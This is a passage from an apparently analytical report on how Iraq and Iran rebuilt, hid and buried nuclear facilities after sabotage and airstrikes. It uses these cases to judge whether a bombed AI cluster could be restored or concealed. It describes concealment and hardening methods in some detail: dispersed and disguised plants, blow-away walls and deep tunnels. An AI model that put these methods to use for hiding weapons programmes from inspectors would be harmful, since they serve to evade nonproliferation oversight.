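| French | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| CIA, with a blanket of uranium around the core | 10 kg | 6 months |

Five kilograms is enough only for an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build, so the real waits would probably have been longer. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of fuel, less than the 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that Iraq later set as its first production goal.

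Iraq would also have had to deceive the people watching the reactor. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). French technicians also worked at the site every day. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. The reactor would also have used up fuel unusually fast, and France could have stopped supplying more.

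Despite the Osirak reactor's limits, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said in 1975 that buying it was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concludes that Iraq meant to learn from Osirak and apply the knowledge later in a better reactor that nobody inspected.

### Three attacks in just over two years

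Israel first tried sabotage. On 6 April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, where it was awaiting shipment. France and Iraq continued the project, and the first fuel reached Iraq in July 1980. In late September, days after the Iran–Iraq war began, Iranian jets attacked the site. They hit "only secondary buildings", according to a CIA report quoted in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025).

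On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes an Israeli cabinet debate in October 1980 about whether to attack. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned Iraq's ability to build a bomb, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin overruled them.

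Israel attacked the same project twice, the second time after France and Iraq had openly continued it. Continuing the project gave Israel a target, but it probably didn't change what Israel believed about Iraq's intentions, because Israel had feared the finished reactor from the start. Begin also had a deadline that the attacker of an AI cluster does not have, because he wanted to strike before the reactor started up so that the bombs wouldn't release radioactive material.

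### The failure to replace the reactor

The bombs wrecked the reactor's containment vessel and control room, but many of the parts below ground had little or no damage. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, estimated that the French could rebuild Osirak in one to three years, or longer if Israel interfered again. Iraq announced that it would rebuild, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay.

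The obstacles to rebuilding the reactor were mostly outside Iraq's control. The war with Iran kept European engineers away and strained the budget, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a repost of an account by the US National Security Archive. France also decided to supply a rebuilt reactor only with Caramel, a new fuel with 7% uranium-235. Caramel couldn't serve as the core of a bomb and was less suitable for making plutonium. By early 1984 France had shelved the project.

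Iraq also looked into buying a power reactor. The CIA thought Iraq might have reasoned that Israel would face much stronger condemnation for bombing a civilian power station. The purchase would have let Iraq rebuild openly and rely on the threat of condemnation to deter another strike, but the negotiations appeared to stall.

In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret reactor that would use natural uranium and heavy water. It intended to take pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the ruins of Osirak. The plan never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq largely abandoned it in 1988 because uranium enrichment looked more promising.

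### The secret turn to enrichment

Enrichment had begun as a parallel effort within months of the raid. In September 1981 President Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom the regime had imprisoned on suspicion of working with the opposition. Saddam told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and should recover from the bombing and build a nuclear weapon in secret.

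Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would prove Iraq's intentions to its enemies. IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the hidden programme continued elsewhere.

Iraq's scientists chose electromagnetic isotope separation as their main method. Each machine turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the more common uranium-238, so it follows a tighter curve and lands in a different collector. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and later published much of the technology. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), David Albright, who took part in the later inspections, writes that the method appealed to Iraq because its engineers could design and build the prototypes themselves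 and the main equipment wasn't on international export control lists. The machines also worked independently, so the failure of one didn't stop the others.

The method was slow, expensive and wasteful of uranium, so Iraq also tried others. Gaseous diffusion, its second choice, made little progress. In 1987 the diffusion team moved to a separate site and switched to centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that Iraq had considered too difficult in 1981. German engineers gave essential help from 1988. Iraq pursued at least five approaches in all, including chemical and laser methods.

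Iraq tried to make the sites hard to find and destroy. According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB taught Iraq to scatter and disguise its factories and to block the heat that might give them away. It also taught Iraq to build "blow-away" walls, which would give way in an explosion and leave enough of the structure standing for a quick repair. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq planned 90 separation machines, engineers buried the power lines so that nobody could judge how much electricity the plant used.

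Iraq also built a copy of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres from Baghdad. Albright infers that the copy was a backup in case an attacker found and destroyed one plant but missed the other. Iraq hired a Yugoslav company for Tarmiya but used only Iraqis at Ash Sharqat, which reduced the risk of a leak. It planned to equip the two plants at roughly the same time, but in 1990 it decided to finish Tarmiya first because it was short of trained staff and had little housing at the remote Ash Sharqat site.

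### How much the programme grew

Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew after the attack from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Other sources describe similar staffing. The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Its *Nuclear* (2004), a volume of the Duelfer Report, puts the enrichment office at no more than several hundred people when it opened in January 1982, and the whole nuclear programme at several thousand by early 1991. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites the inspector David Kay's estimate of about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

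The cost is less certain. The Middle East Policy Council gives an initial estimate of $5 billion, which later doubled. Albright says only that enrichment cost more than $1 billion.

Much of the expansion came years after the raid. Iraq signed the contract for Tarmiya in April 1987, and the Iraq Survey Group found that serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure began only near the last year of the war with Iran, which ended in 1988. Comparing the programme's staff in 1981 and 1991 therefore exaggerates Iraq's immediate reaction to the strike.

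All these people produced very little. Only eight of Tarmiya's 90 machines were installed by January 1991. Those eight and the experimental machines at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak stood, had made about 1.3 kilograms of weakly enriched uranium. By Albright's figures, it contained roughly 73 grams of uranium-235, about 0.5% of what Iraq needed for its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade material. The centrifuge team had only one working machine of the 1,000 it wanted.

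After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government ordered its scientists to build a bomb within six months by diverting the highly enriched reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection, including fuel France had supplied for Osirak. The 1981 raid had destroyed the reactor but left Iraq with this fuel. The scientists had fallen several months behind by January 1991, when coalition bombing stopped the work.

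### What outsiders missed

Two years after Iraq turned to enrichment, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there. It correctly noted that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but it thought Iraq's only realistic routes to bomb material before the early 1990s were rebuilding Osirak or building another reactor. It dismissed laser enrichment and missed the method Iraq had chosen.

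In 1991, coalition aircraft largely destroyed the plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, but they didn't attack the centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya or the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat, because planners hadn't found either site. Western governments knew before the war that Iraq was working on centrifuges, but they didn't know the programme's full extent or all its locations.

Iraq left the secret programme out of its declaration to inspectors in April 1991. It admitted to large-scale enrichment that summer, after inspectors had seized parts of the separation machines. IAEA inspectors also disabled equipment that Iraq had used to make about six grams of plutonium in secret. Iraq could therefore cheat on a small scale, but it would have needed several kilograms for a bomb. Inspectors learned of the six-month bomb project only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run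 the programme, defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

Some suspicions were wrong. An IAEA team later searched a site thought to hold an underground plutonium reactor and found no sign of one. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, such suspicions can be enough to prompt an attack.

### Whether the strike bought time

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid had mixed effects. It triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In her account, Iraq's earlier pursuit of a bomb was "both directionless and disorganized" and lacked the basic organisation and budget to build one. The raid refocused Saddam's attention and gave ambitious nuclear scientists an opening to persuade him. Ten years later,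 despite great inefficiency, Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Reiter is more sceptical that the strike caused any substantial delay. He argues that Osirak would have made too little plutonium, that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed any diversion, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. If he is right, the strike prompted Iraq to replace a reactor that wouldn't have led to a bomb with a programme that might have. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, also sees no evidence of delay and thinks the attack may have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb.

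Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Bill Clinton said the raid had kept Saddam from "developing nuclear power". In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), Ford, a US Air Force officer, credits the strike with gaining Israel at least five to ten years, though he accepts that it may have strengthened Iraq's desire for the bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, says the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which it never mastered.

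Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid delayed one. Reiter notes that Iraqi scientists still hadn't solved several weapon design problems, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb too. Tamsett also assumes that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above even the Israeli estimate of 8. But Reiter's argument depends on inspectors and France doing their jobs for years, during a war, against a government determined to deceive them. Someone who doubts that they would have done so has more reason to think the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

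The 1991 war and the inspections after it, not the raid, ended the programme. Jafar had expected enough centrifuges for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Fields thinks Iraq could well have had a nuclear capability by the mid-to-late 1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait. If the strike did delay an Iraqi bomb, the delay proved valuable largely because Saddam made the mistake of starting a war that brought inspectors into Iraq, which Israel couldn't have foreseen in 1981.

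The Iraqi testimony also needs some caution, because the scientists had reasons to present their earlier work as innocent, and former colleagues accused one of them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating his role. In *Osirak Revisited*, Lewis (2005) found that the scientists unanimously said Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme and that the secret enrichment effort began right after the raid. The enrichment office opened seven months after the attack, which supports their account. Jafar told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the strike. But Albright also records that Iraqi scientists had studied enrichment since the 1970s, so the raid seems to have prompted the decision to pursue it more than the idea itself.

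### Why Iraq hid the programme

According to the Iraq Survey Group, Israel's destruction of Osirak and Iraq's failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s. In that statement, the group does not say whether Iraq hid the programme because it feared another attack.

Some of Iraq's precautions make sense only as protection against bombing. Blow-away walls don't hide anything from inspectors, and a duplicate plant is most useful to an owner who expects to lose the first. The secrecy is harder to interpret, because an NPT member that wants a bomb has to hide its work from inspectors even if nobody threatens to attack it. Iraq was also at war with Iran, whose jets had already bombed Tuwaitha, so it had reason to scatter important factories whatever Israel did.

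Iraq decided on enrichment in late 1981, about two years before France shelved the reactor, so losing the French supplier doesn't explain that decision. The loss better explains why enrichment became the main effort. If France had rebuilt Osirak quickly, Iraq might have kept both projects going, with the reactor drawing attention away from the hidden enrichment work.

What Saddam told Jafar, and the timing of Jafar's release, are consistent with the raid having strengthened Saddam's motivation to build a bomb. But he had wanted one since at least 1975, and the war with Iran gave him another reason. The programme's expansion in 1987 and 1988 came too late to be a direct reaction to the raid. By then, the end of the war, German help and Kamel's growing control of the programme probably mattered more.

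Most plausibly, the raid led Iraq to start work on enrichment in 1981, the need to evade inspectors made secrecy essential, and the fear of bombing influenced how Iraq built its plants. Iraq then failed to replace the reactor, which left enrichment as its best remaining option. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

One case can show that a state may respond to a strike with a larger hidden programme, but not how often this happens. Israel also bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and the Arms Control Association treats that raid as an example of how force can work against a country that lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that states that have barely started a nuclear programme may give up after a strike, those that have mastered the technology may speed up, and those partway along may do either. She offers this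 as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

### How far the comparison with an AI cluster holds

Iraq could hide its programme because it had another technical route. It replaced a conspicuous reactor, bought from abroad, with machines that it could largely build at home and install in ordinary-looking factories. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent, because every established way of training a frontier model needs a great deal of compute. A hidden project would still need accelerators, electricity and cooling. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, but Iraq's experience doesn't show that a developer could hide the rest.

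Iraq could also tolerate slow progress. After nine years of enrichment work, it had made only a tiny fraction of the material needed for one bomb. An AI developer that accepted such a long delay to stay hidden would almost certainly lose a race against rivals who kept training in the open. It might still hide if it cared more about eventually having the capability than about getting it first.

Iraq's trouble with its supplier is a closer parallel to the AI case. France had the skill to rebuild Osirak within a few years, but it insisted on safer fuel and then shelved the work. If the owner of a bombed cluster depends on foreign chips, the seller could also attach new conditions or refuse to supply a second set.

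The attacker can also lose information. The strike ended the daily reports that French technicians had filed from the reactor, and foreign governments could no longer use the fuel supply to check what Iraq was doing. Foreign customers, engineers or inspectors at a country's AI clusters give its rivals similar information, and the country might well shut them out after an attack. The attacker would then have less evidence about the next project than it had about the first.

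Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, so its experience can't show whether Israel would have bombed a second reactor on the same site. Iran has since rebuilt damaged nuclear sites where satellites could see the work, so its record is more direct evidence on that question.

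## Iran after sabotage and after bombing

Since 2009, Iran's nuclear programme has been attacked with a computer worm, hidden explosives, drones and some of the heaviest non-nuclear bombs ever made. Iran usually rebuilt, sometimes on the same spot and sometimes inside a mountain, and inspectors or satellites recorded much of the work. Israel bombed one site, Iran rebuilt it in view of commercial satellites, and Israel bombed it again.

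Most of the attacks before 2024 aimed to slow uranium enrichment. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which it connects in groups called cascades. Its largest enrichment plant is under concrete and earth at Natanz, and a smaller one is inside a mountain at Fordow.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems at Natanz in 2009. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. According to IAEA inspection reports, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 machines around the end of 2009. By November 2010, 4,816 were enriching.

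The worm may not have caused the whole drop, because Iran's early centrifuges often broke on their own. By the IAEA's figures, Natanz's production of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride rose from about 85 kilograms a month in the summer of 2009 to about 124 kilograms a month from February to October 2010. The analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the worm was not very effective and may even have benefited Iran. But more than half of the installed machines stood idle for most of 2010, and without the worm Iran might have put them into operation sooner.

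Iran could recover within about a year because it built its own centrifuges and had thousands to spare. Few owners of AI accelerators could recover as quickly from similar sabotage.

### The sabotage of 2020 and 2021

On 2 July 2020 a fire wrecked the above-ground building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, considers sabotage the likely cause. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced that Iran would build a larger, more modern replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", and work began that year at the site that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran kept assembling centrifuges elsewhere, as the mountain site was apparently still not in operation six years later.

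On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment halls. Centrifuges can shake themselves apart as they slow down, so a sudden power cut may destroy many at once. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. On 24 May the IAEA found 20 cascades enriching uranium, compared with the 35 to 37 that a diplomat said had been running before the explosion. After six weeks, the plant was therefore running more than half its earlier number of cascades, though full recovery took longer.

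Two days after the explosion, Iran announced it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from a previous maximum of about 20%. It started within the week, at a smaller plant above ground. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage. Iran might have taken this step anyway, because it had been breaking the limits of the 2015 nuclear agreement since 2019 and its parliament had ordered more enrichment in December 2020. But the timing suggests that the explosion at least brought the decision forward. UN experts think Iran now has more than 970 pounds (440 kilograms) of 60% uranium (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). By the IAEA's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

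In June 2021 a drone hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Production resumed there after about two months. Iran later moved the work to Isfahan, and in 2022 it installed some of the machines from Karaj in an underground hall at Natanz. The drone also damaged the IAEA's cameras, and Iran didn't let inspectors replace them until the end of the year, so outsiders couldn't count the parts Iran made in the meantime.

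After the Karaj attack, Iran also put a protective cage around a building at Isfahan to guard against another drone, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026). The institute is a Washington research group, led by the former inspector David Albright, that studies satellite images of nuclear sites. The cage offered no protection against aircraft, and the building was in ruins by January 2026.

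All of these attacks except the fire caused delays of months rather than years. Iran could have shortened the delay from the fire by rebuilding the assembly hall on the surface. It repaired the enrichment halls in place, where they already had some protection, but moved the exposed assembly and manufacturing work underground.

### What heavy bombs could and could not reach

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to TWZ's *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators* (2026). Each bomb weighs 30,000 pounds. Only the B-2 can carry it in combat, and each B-2 can carry two, so the fourteen bombs were a full load for seven aircraft.

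At Fordow, the bombers aimed six bombs down each of two air shafts, which let the bombs reach much deeper than they could have through solid rock. Experts who looked at the first satellite pictures thought the plant had suffered severe damage and might be destroyed, but they couldn't confirm it (ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show ‘severe damage’ to Fordow, but experts disagree*). An attacker often can't see the damage it has done to a deep site, which makes it even harder than usual to judge how long the owner needs to recover.

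Iran probably keeps much of its enriched uranium in deep tunnels at Isfahan. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes* reports that the United States only buried the tunnel entrances, because the Pentagon believed its bombs couldn't destroy what lay inside. Analysts also doubt that even the GBU-57 could destroy the halls at Pickaxe Mountain, which lie up to 100 metres down in granite.

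An attacker can do a lot of harm to a site it can't destroy by blocking the entrances. Workers and equipment can't get in until the owner digs through, and the attacker can then block the entrances again. This only works while the attacker knows where all the entrances are, and it leaves everything inside intact.

The protection may not last either. The United States awarded a contract for a prototype successor bomb in September 2025, and in June 2026 its air force was looking for companies that could make the weapon. Just before the 2026 war, an official approved emergency repairs to an underground test site in New Mexico. Sources told CNN that the test planned there was part of an effort to reach Iran's deepest facilities, though CNN couldn't confirm that the test took place.

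### The large plants that Iran left in ruins

Iran made almost no visible attempt to restore its main nuclear plants after the 2025 bombing. Rodgers found virtually no activity at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan that autumn. The bombs had destroyed transformers and generators at Natanz, and Iran hadn't replaced them. Debris still blocked roads at Isfahan. Images from June and July 2026 again showed no restoration at the three sites, according to *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, The Jerusalem Post's account of a CNN analysis.

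By January 2026 Iran had put a new roof on one destroyed building at Isfahan and cleared a path through the one next to it. At Fordow it piled earth across roads leading to the tunnels, as pictures in Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'* (2026) show. A roof could hide salvage work from satellites, and earth barriers make it harder for vehicles to get in. These changes look more like efforts to protect or recover what is left than to restart enrichment.

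Iran may have held back because it expected more bombs, but it also had other reasons. Israel had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the attackers' precision suggested that they had spies deep inside the programme. Iran arrested more than 700 people on suspicion of spying for Israel. Rodgers notes reports that some surviving scientists no longer trusted their bodyguards, and expects fear and secrecy to slow any rebuilding. The same fear and secrecy could slow a bombed AI developer if the attacker had clearly relied on insiders, even if all its researchers survived.

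The enriched uranium also gives Iran a reason not to hurry. It was the most valuable product of the ruined plants and took years to make, and most of it probably survived underground. A surviving copy of a model's weights gives a cluster's owner a similar reason, but the owner can use the copy at any other site with enough accelerators, while Iran needs to dig out its uranium and enrich it further before it can build a bomb of the usual kind.

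Although Iran had left Natanz in ruins, the attackers hit the plant's underground access points twice in the first days of the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026).

### Taleghan 2

Iran behaved very differently at Taleghan 2, a much smaller site in the Parchin military complex, about 30 kilometres from Tehran. In the early 2000s Iran used a steel chamber there to test explosives for nuclear weapons. After the IAEA asked to visit in 2011, Iran spent years clearing out the building, and the site then looked abandoned for a while. Pictures from 2021 onwards showed new equipment outside and, occasionally, a parked vehicle.

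Israel destroyed the building on 25 October 2024, in an attack on Iran that also hit three missile-fuel buildings at Parchin. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024) says that a Western government confirmed recent work there related to nuclear weapons. An Israeli source told the institute that sending a message was one of several reasons for the strike. Within ten days Iran had built a makeshift cover over the ruins and screens around them, probably to hide the removal of sensitive equipment.

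Rebuilding started almost seven months later. *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, describes a black temporary cover in a picture from 20 May 2025 and new foundations by 12 June, the day before Israel went to war. Israel bombed other parts of Parchin during that war but not Taleghan 2. By 30 August workers were putting up an arched building of about 45 by 17 metres, with smaller ones beside it.

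Between September and November, pictures showed a metal cylinder 36 metres long inside the main building. It resembled a chamber for containing explosions, but its purpose remains uncertain. By 25 December a concrete shell was about half finished (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026, *Recent Satellite Imagery shows the Construction of a Concrete Sarcophagus*). By 17 January the shell covered nearly everything, and piles of earth were ready on the hill above. *Imagery Update* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) also reports that Iran reopened an old anti-aircraft gun position in July 2025 and built two more that summer. In February Iran buried much of the site in soil.

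The hardening did not stop the next attack. The site was intact on 6 March 2026, when bombs fell elsewhere in Parchin, but a picture from 11 March showed three large holes in the roof (i24NEWS's *Satellite imagery shows heavy damage at Iranian nuclear test facility*). TWZ first suspected American GBU-57s, but later added that Israel, which has none, said it had carried out the strike. So an air force without the largest bunker-busters overcame about nine months of building and hardening. A few metres of concrete and soil clearly protect a building less well than a mountain does.

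The shell may have made the damage easier to repair, though. *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* (Crissy, 2026) reports that crews were clearing debris and covering the three holes in early June 2026. They soon began to seal the holes. Work began almost seven months after the first strike, but within three months of the second. Satellite images can't show whether anything inside survived. Work may have begun unseen before June, because the American government restricted commercial satellite images of the region for part of the war.

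By 13 September, Iran had stretched a tarpaulin over the site and added a thick concrete apron on one side. Bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers were at work around it. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* quotes the institute as asking why Iran keeps rebuilding it. Iran may be doing so partly because the building backs into a hillside that suits work with explosives. It may also want to show that it won't give up a site just because Israel has bombed it.

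### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain lies about a mile south of Natanz. After the June 2025 bombing, Iran sped up work it had begun there in 2020. Between 30 June and 30 September, it built a wall around the whole site, extended tunnel entrances and covered them with gravel and sand. Taddonio (2025) reports in *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* that Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, confirmed that Iran was still using the site.

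The work continued during the 2026 war and after Iran committed that June to freeze its nuclear programme. Bermudez found that construction in 2026 exceeded that of any earlier year. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reports that the same study, using pictures up to 9 August, found that Iran had raised and hardened the tunnel entrances, paved the internal roads, and flattened or removed the excavated rock. CSIS thinks Iran has largely moved from digging to building inside the tunnels.

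The site's purpose may have changed since 2020. Iran originally planned to assemble centrifuges there, but Rodgers suggests it might now also make uranium metal, as it used to at Isfahan, or secretly enrich uranium. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It estimates that the site isn't yet ready for enrichment, if that's what Iran intends.

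Reports conflict on whether anyone has bombed Pickaxe Mountain. In July, The Jerusalem Post wrote that American and Israeli strikes had damaged Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain several times. Ten days later, Norman and colleagues reported that nobody had struck Pickaxe Mountain in the 2026 war. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, says it had never been a target, and Ynet's *Construction at Iran's 'Mountain of Mashing' Surges Over the Year* describes it as unscathed in both wars. The Jerusalem Post's claim is true of Parchin, and the article probably conflated the two sites. A picture from 7 March 2026 shows a destroyed vehicle at Pickaxe Mountain, so a small surface attack is possible, but there is no good evidence of an attack on the tunnels.

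President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain. In July he said that American forces would hit the area "pretty soon, and very heavily", but they apparently didn't. Israel National News' *Pickaxe Mountain* reports that he has also said the United States might blow up the site if Iran resumed nuclear activity there. On 26 November he said that any new campaign would definitely include it, but also that his government had seen no "real activity" there recently. If he means this literally, the United States would attack if Iran used the site, and Iran can keep building there as long as the Americans believe that nothing is running inside.

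The attacker can watch lorries and concrete from above, but it cannot easily tell whether there are centrifuges inside a mountain. A buried AI cluster in use would be harder to hide, because it would draw far more electricity and give off far more heat than centrifuges do.

### What inspectors can no longer count

The centrifuge numbers for 2010 and 2021 exist because inspectors could enter Natanz and count. No such figures exist for the period since June 2025, because Iran has kept the IAEA out of all the bombed sites. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

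Days before the 2025 bombing, the head of the IAEA said that Iran was building a third enrichment plant, near Isfahan. Iran has declared the plant but has never let inspectors in, and the agency is "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

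Iran says talks on monitoring can't go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). It may sincerely fear that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets, but it would also give this reason if it had something to hide. Either way, the attackers are now less able to tell whether their strikes worked and whether Iran is rebuilding, and this uncertainty could lead them to bomb again.

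### Whether rebuilding brought the second strike

Taleghan 2 looks at first like proof that visible rebuilding invites another attack. The other sites make the connection much less clear:

| Site and war | Visible construction beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taleghan 2, June 2025 | New foundations | Not bombed |
| Pickaxe Mountain, June 2025 | Five years of tunnelling | Not bombed |
| Taleghan 2, 2026 | A complete new building under concrete and soil | Bombed in March |
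| Natanz, 2026 | Almost none | Access points bombed in March |
| Pickaxe Mountain, 2026 | New wall and stronger tunnel entrances | Tunnels apparently not bombed as of 27 November |

The timing at Taleghan 2 also suggests that the wider war prompted the second strike. About 500 days passed between the two strikes on the site, and Israel was openly at war with Iran on only about 24 of them. Israel waited until the site was much harder to destroy. If it had been reacting to the construction alone, it would have done better to strike in the autumn of 2025, when the cylinder was in place but not yet covered with concrete.

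An attacker already at war, as the Allies were with Germany, risks little by bombing one more target. A rebuilt site may therefore survive for many months and then come under attack as soon as fighting starts for some other reason.

But rebuilding probably did affect Israel's choice of targets. The Times of Israel reports that the military had pointed to the restoration of Taleghan 2 before bombing it again, and Israel would have had little reason to use bunker-busters on the ruins left in 2024. If Iran had left the site alone, Israel would presumably have used those bombs elsewhere. It was already working through a longer list of nuclear targets that month, including another compound it had hit a few days earlier. Iran would have avoided losing a new building, but it might not have suffered fewer attacks overall.

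Rebuilding may also have helped cause the war. The United States and Israel said they were fighting to destroy Iran's nuclear programme, so the programme's overall recovery may have mattered even if no single building did. But the plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were idle, which should have reassured anyone worried mainly about repairs. The surviving uranium and the lack of inspections gave the attackers at least as much reason to worry as rebuilding did. Minutes of the Israeli and American decisions might settle whether rebuilding played a part, but they aren't public.

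Missile-fuel plants at Parchin followed the same pattern. Israel destroyed them in October 2024, Iran restored production, and bombs wrecked them again by March 2026. Iran had an obvious reason to risk another strike, because it uses up missiles in every war and needs to replace them. Like the German fuel plants, the Parchin plants could be worth rebuilding for a few months of output. Rebuilding Taleghan 2 is harder to justify that way unless Iran ran useful experiments there before March, and nobody outside Iran seems to know whether it did.

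Attacks reportedly also hit nuclear construction unrelated to repair. In July 2026, Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the United States of bombing the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power station, which it called a peaceful facility under international safeguards (Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026)). If this account is right, being a declared civilian project gave the site little protection once the war was under way.

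### Whether the bombing drove Iran underground

Iran was burying nuclear facilities long before anyone bombed them. It put the main halls at Natanz underground in the early 2000s, and Western governments revealed the plant inside the mountain at Fordow in 2009. Pickaxe Mountain was a response to a fire, and the third enrichment plant was under construction before the bombing began in June 2025. The bombing therefore can't be the only reason Iran builds underground. Fear of an attack was enough to start the digging, and sabotage gave Iran another reason to continue.

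The bombing may have sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain. Work there increased within three months of the June 2025 strikes, and Iran may have moved equipment to the site that autumn. Some of the surge in 2026 would probably have happened anyway, because a tunnel project needs roads, finished entrances and fittings once the digging is done. Spencer Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security calls the site an "insurance policy" in case negotiations fail, which would give Iran a motive to finish it with or without another attack.

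Iran has also started building at a new site. Cook reports that construction became visible in December 2025 near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain and about 62 kilometres from each. By 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The Institute for Science and International Security says it can't rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks it could be a missile base, because its location and entrances resemble those of other bases.

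Analysts first publicly identified Behjatabad about eleven months after work there became visible, even though Iran is among the world's most closely watched countries. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. But until the site's purpose is clear, an attacker has to decide whether to use scarce bombs on what may be a missile base. That doubt gives Iran some protection whatever the tunnels are for.

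Moving underground has taken Iran a long time. It started work at Pickaxe Mountain almost five years before the bombing of Iran began, and the site still wasn't ready by then. Germany started its underground fuel plants only after it had come under bombing, and never finished them.

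## Whether a rebuilt AI cluster can be hidden, buried or split up

An owner who expects another strike can hide the replacement cluster, bury it or divide it among several sites. Iraq hid its enrichment machines and planned a duplicate plant, and Iran dug enrichment sites into mountains. But an AI cluster uses far more electricity than a hall of centrifuges, and its accelerators have to keep exchanging data, so the methods that worked for enrichment may not work for it.

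### Power and heat

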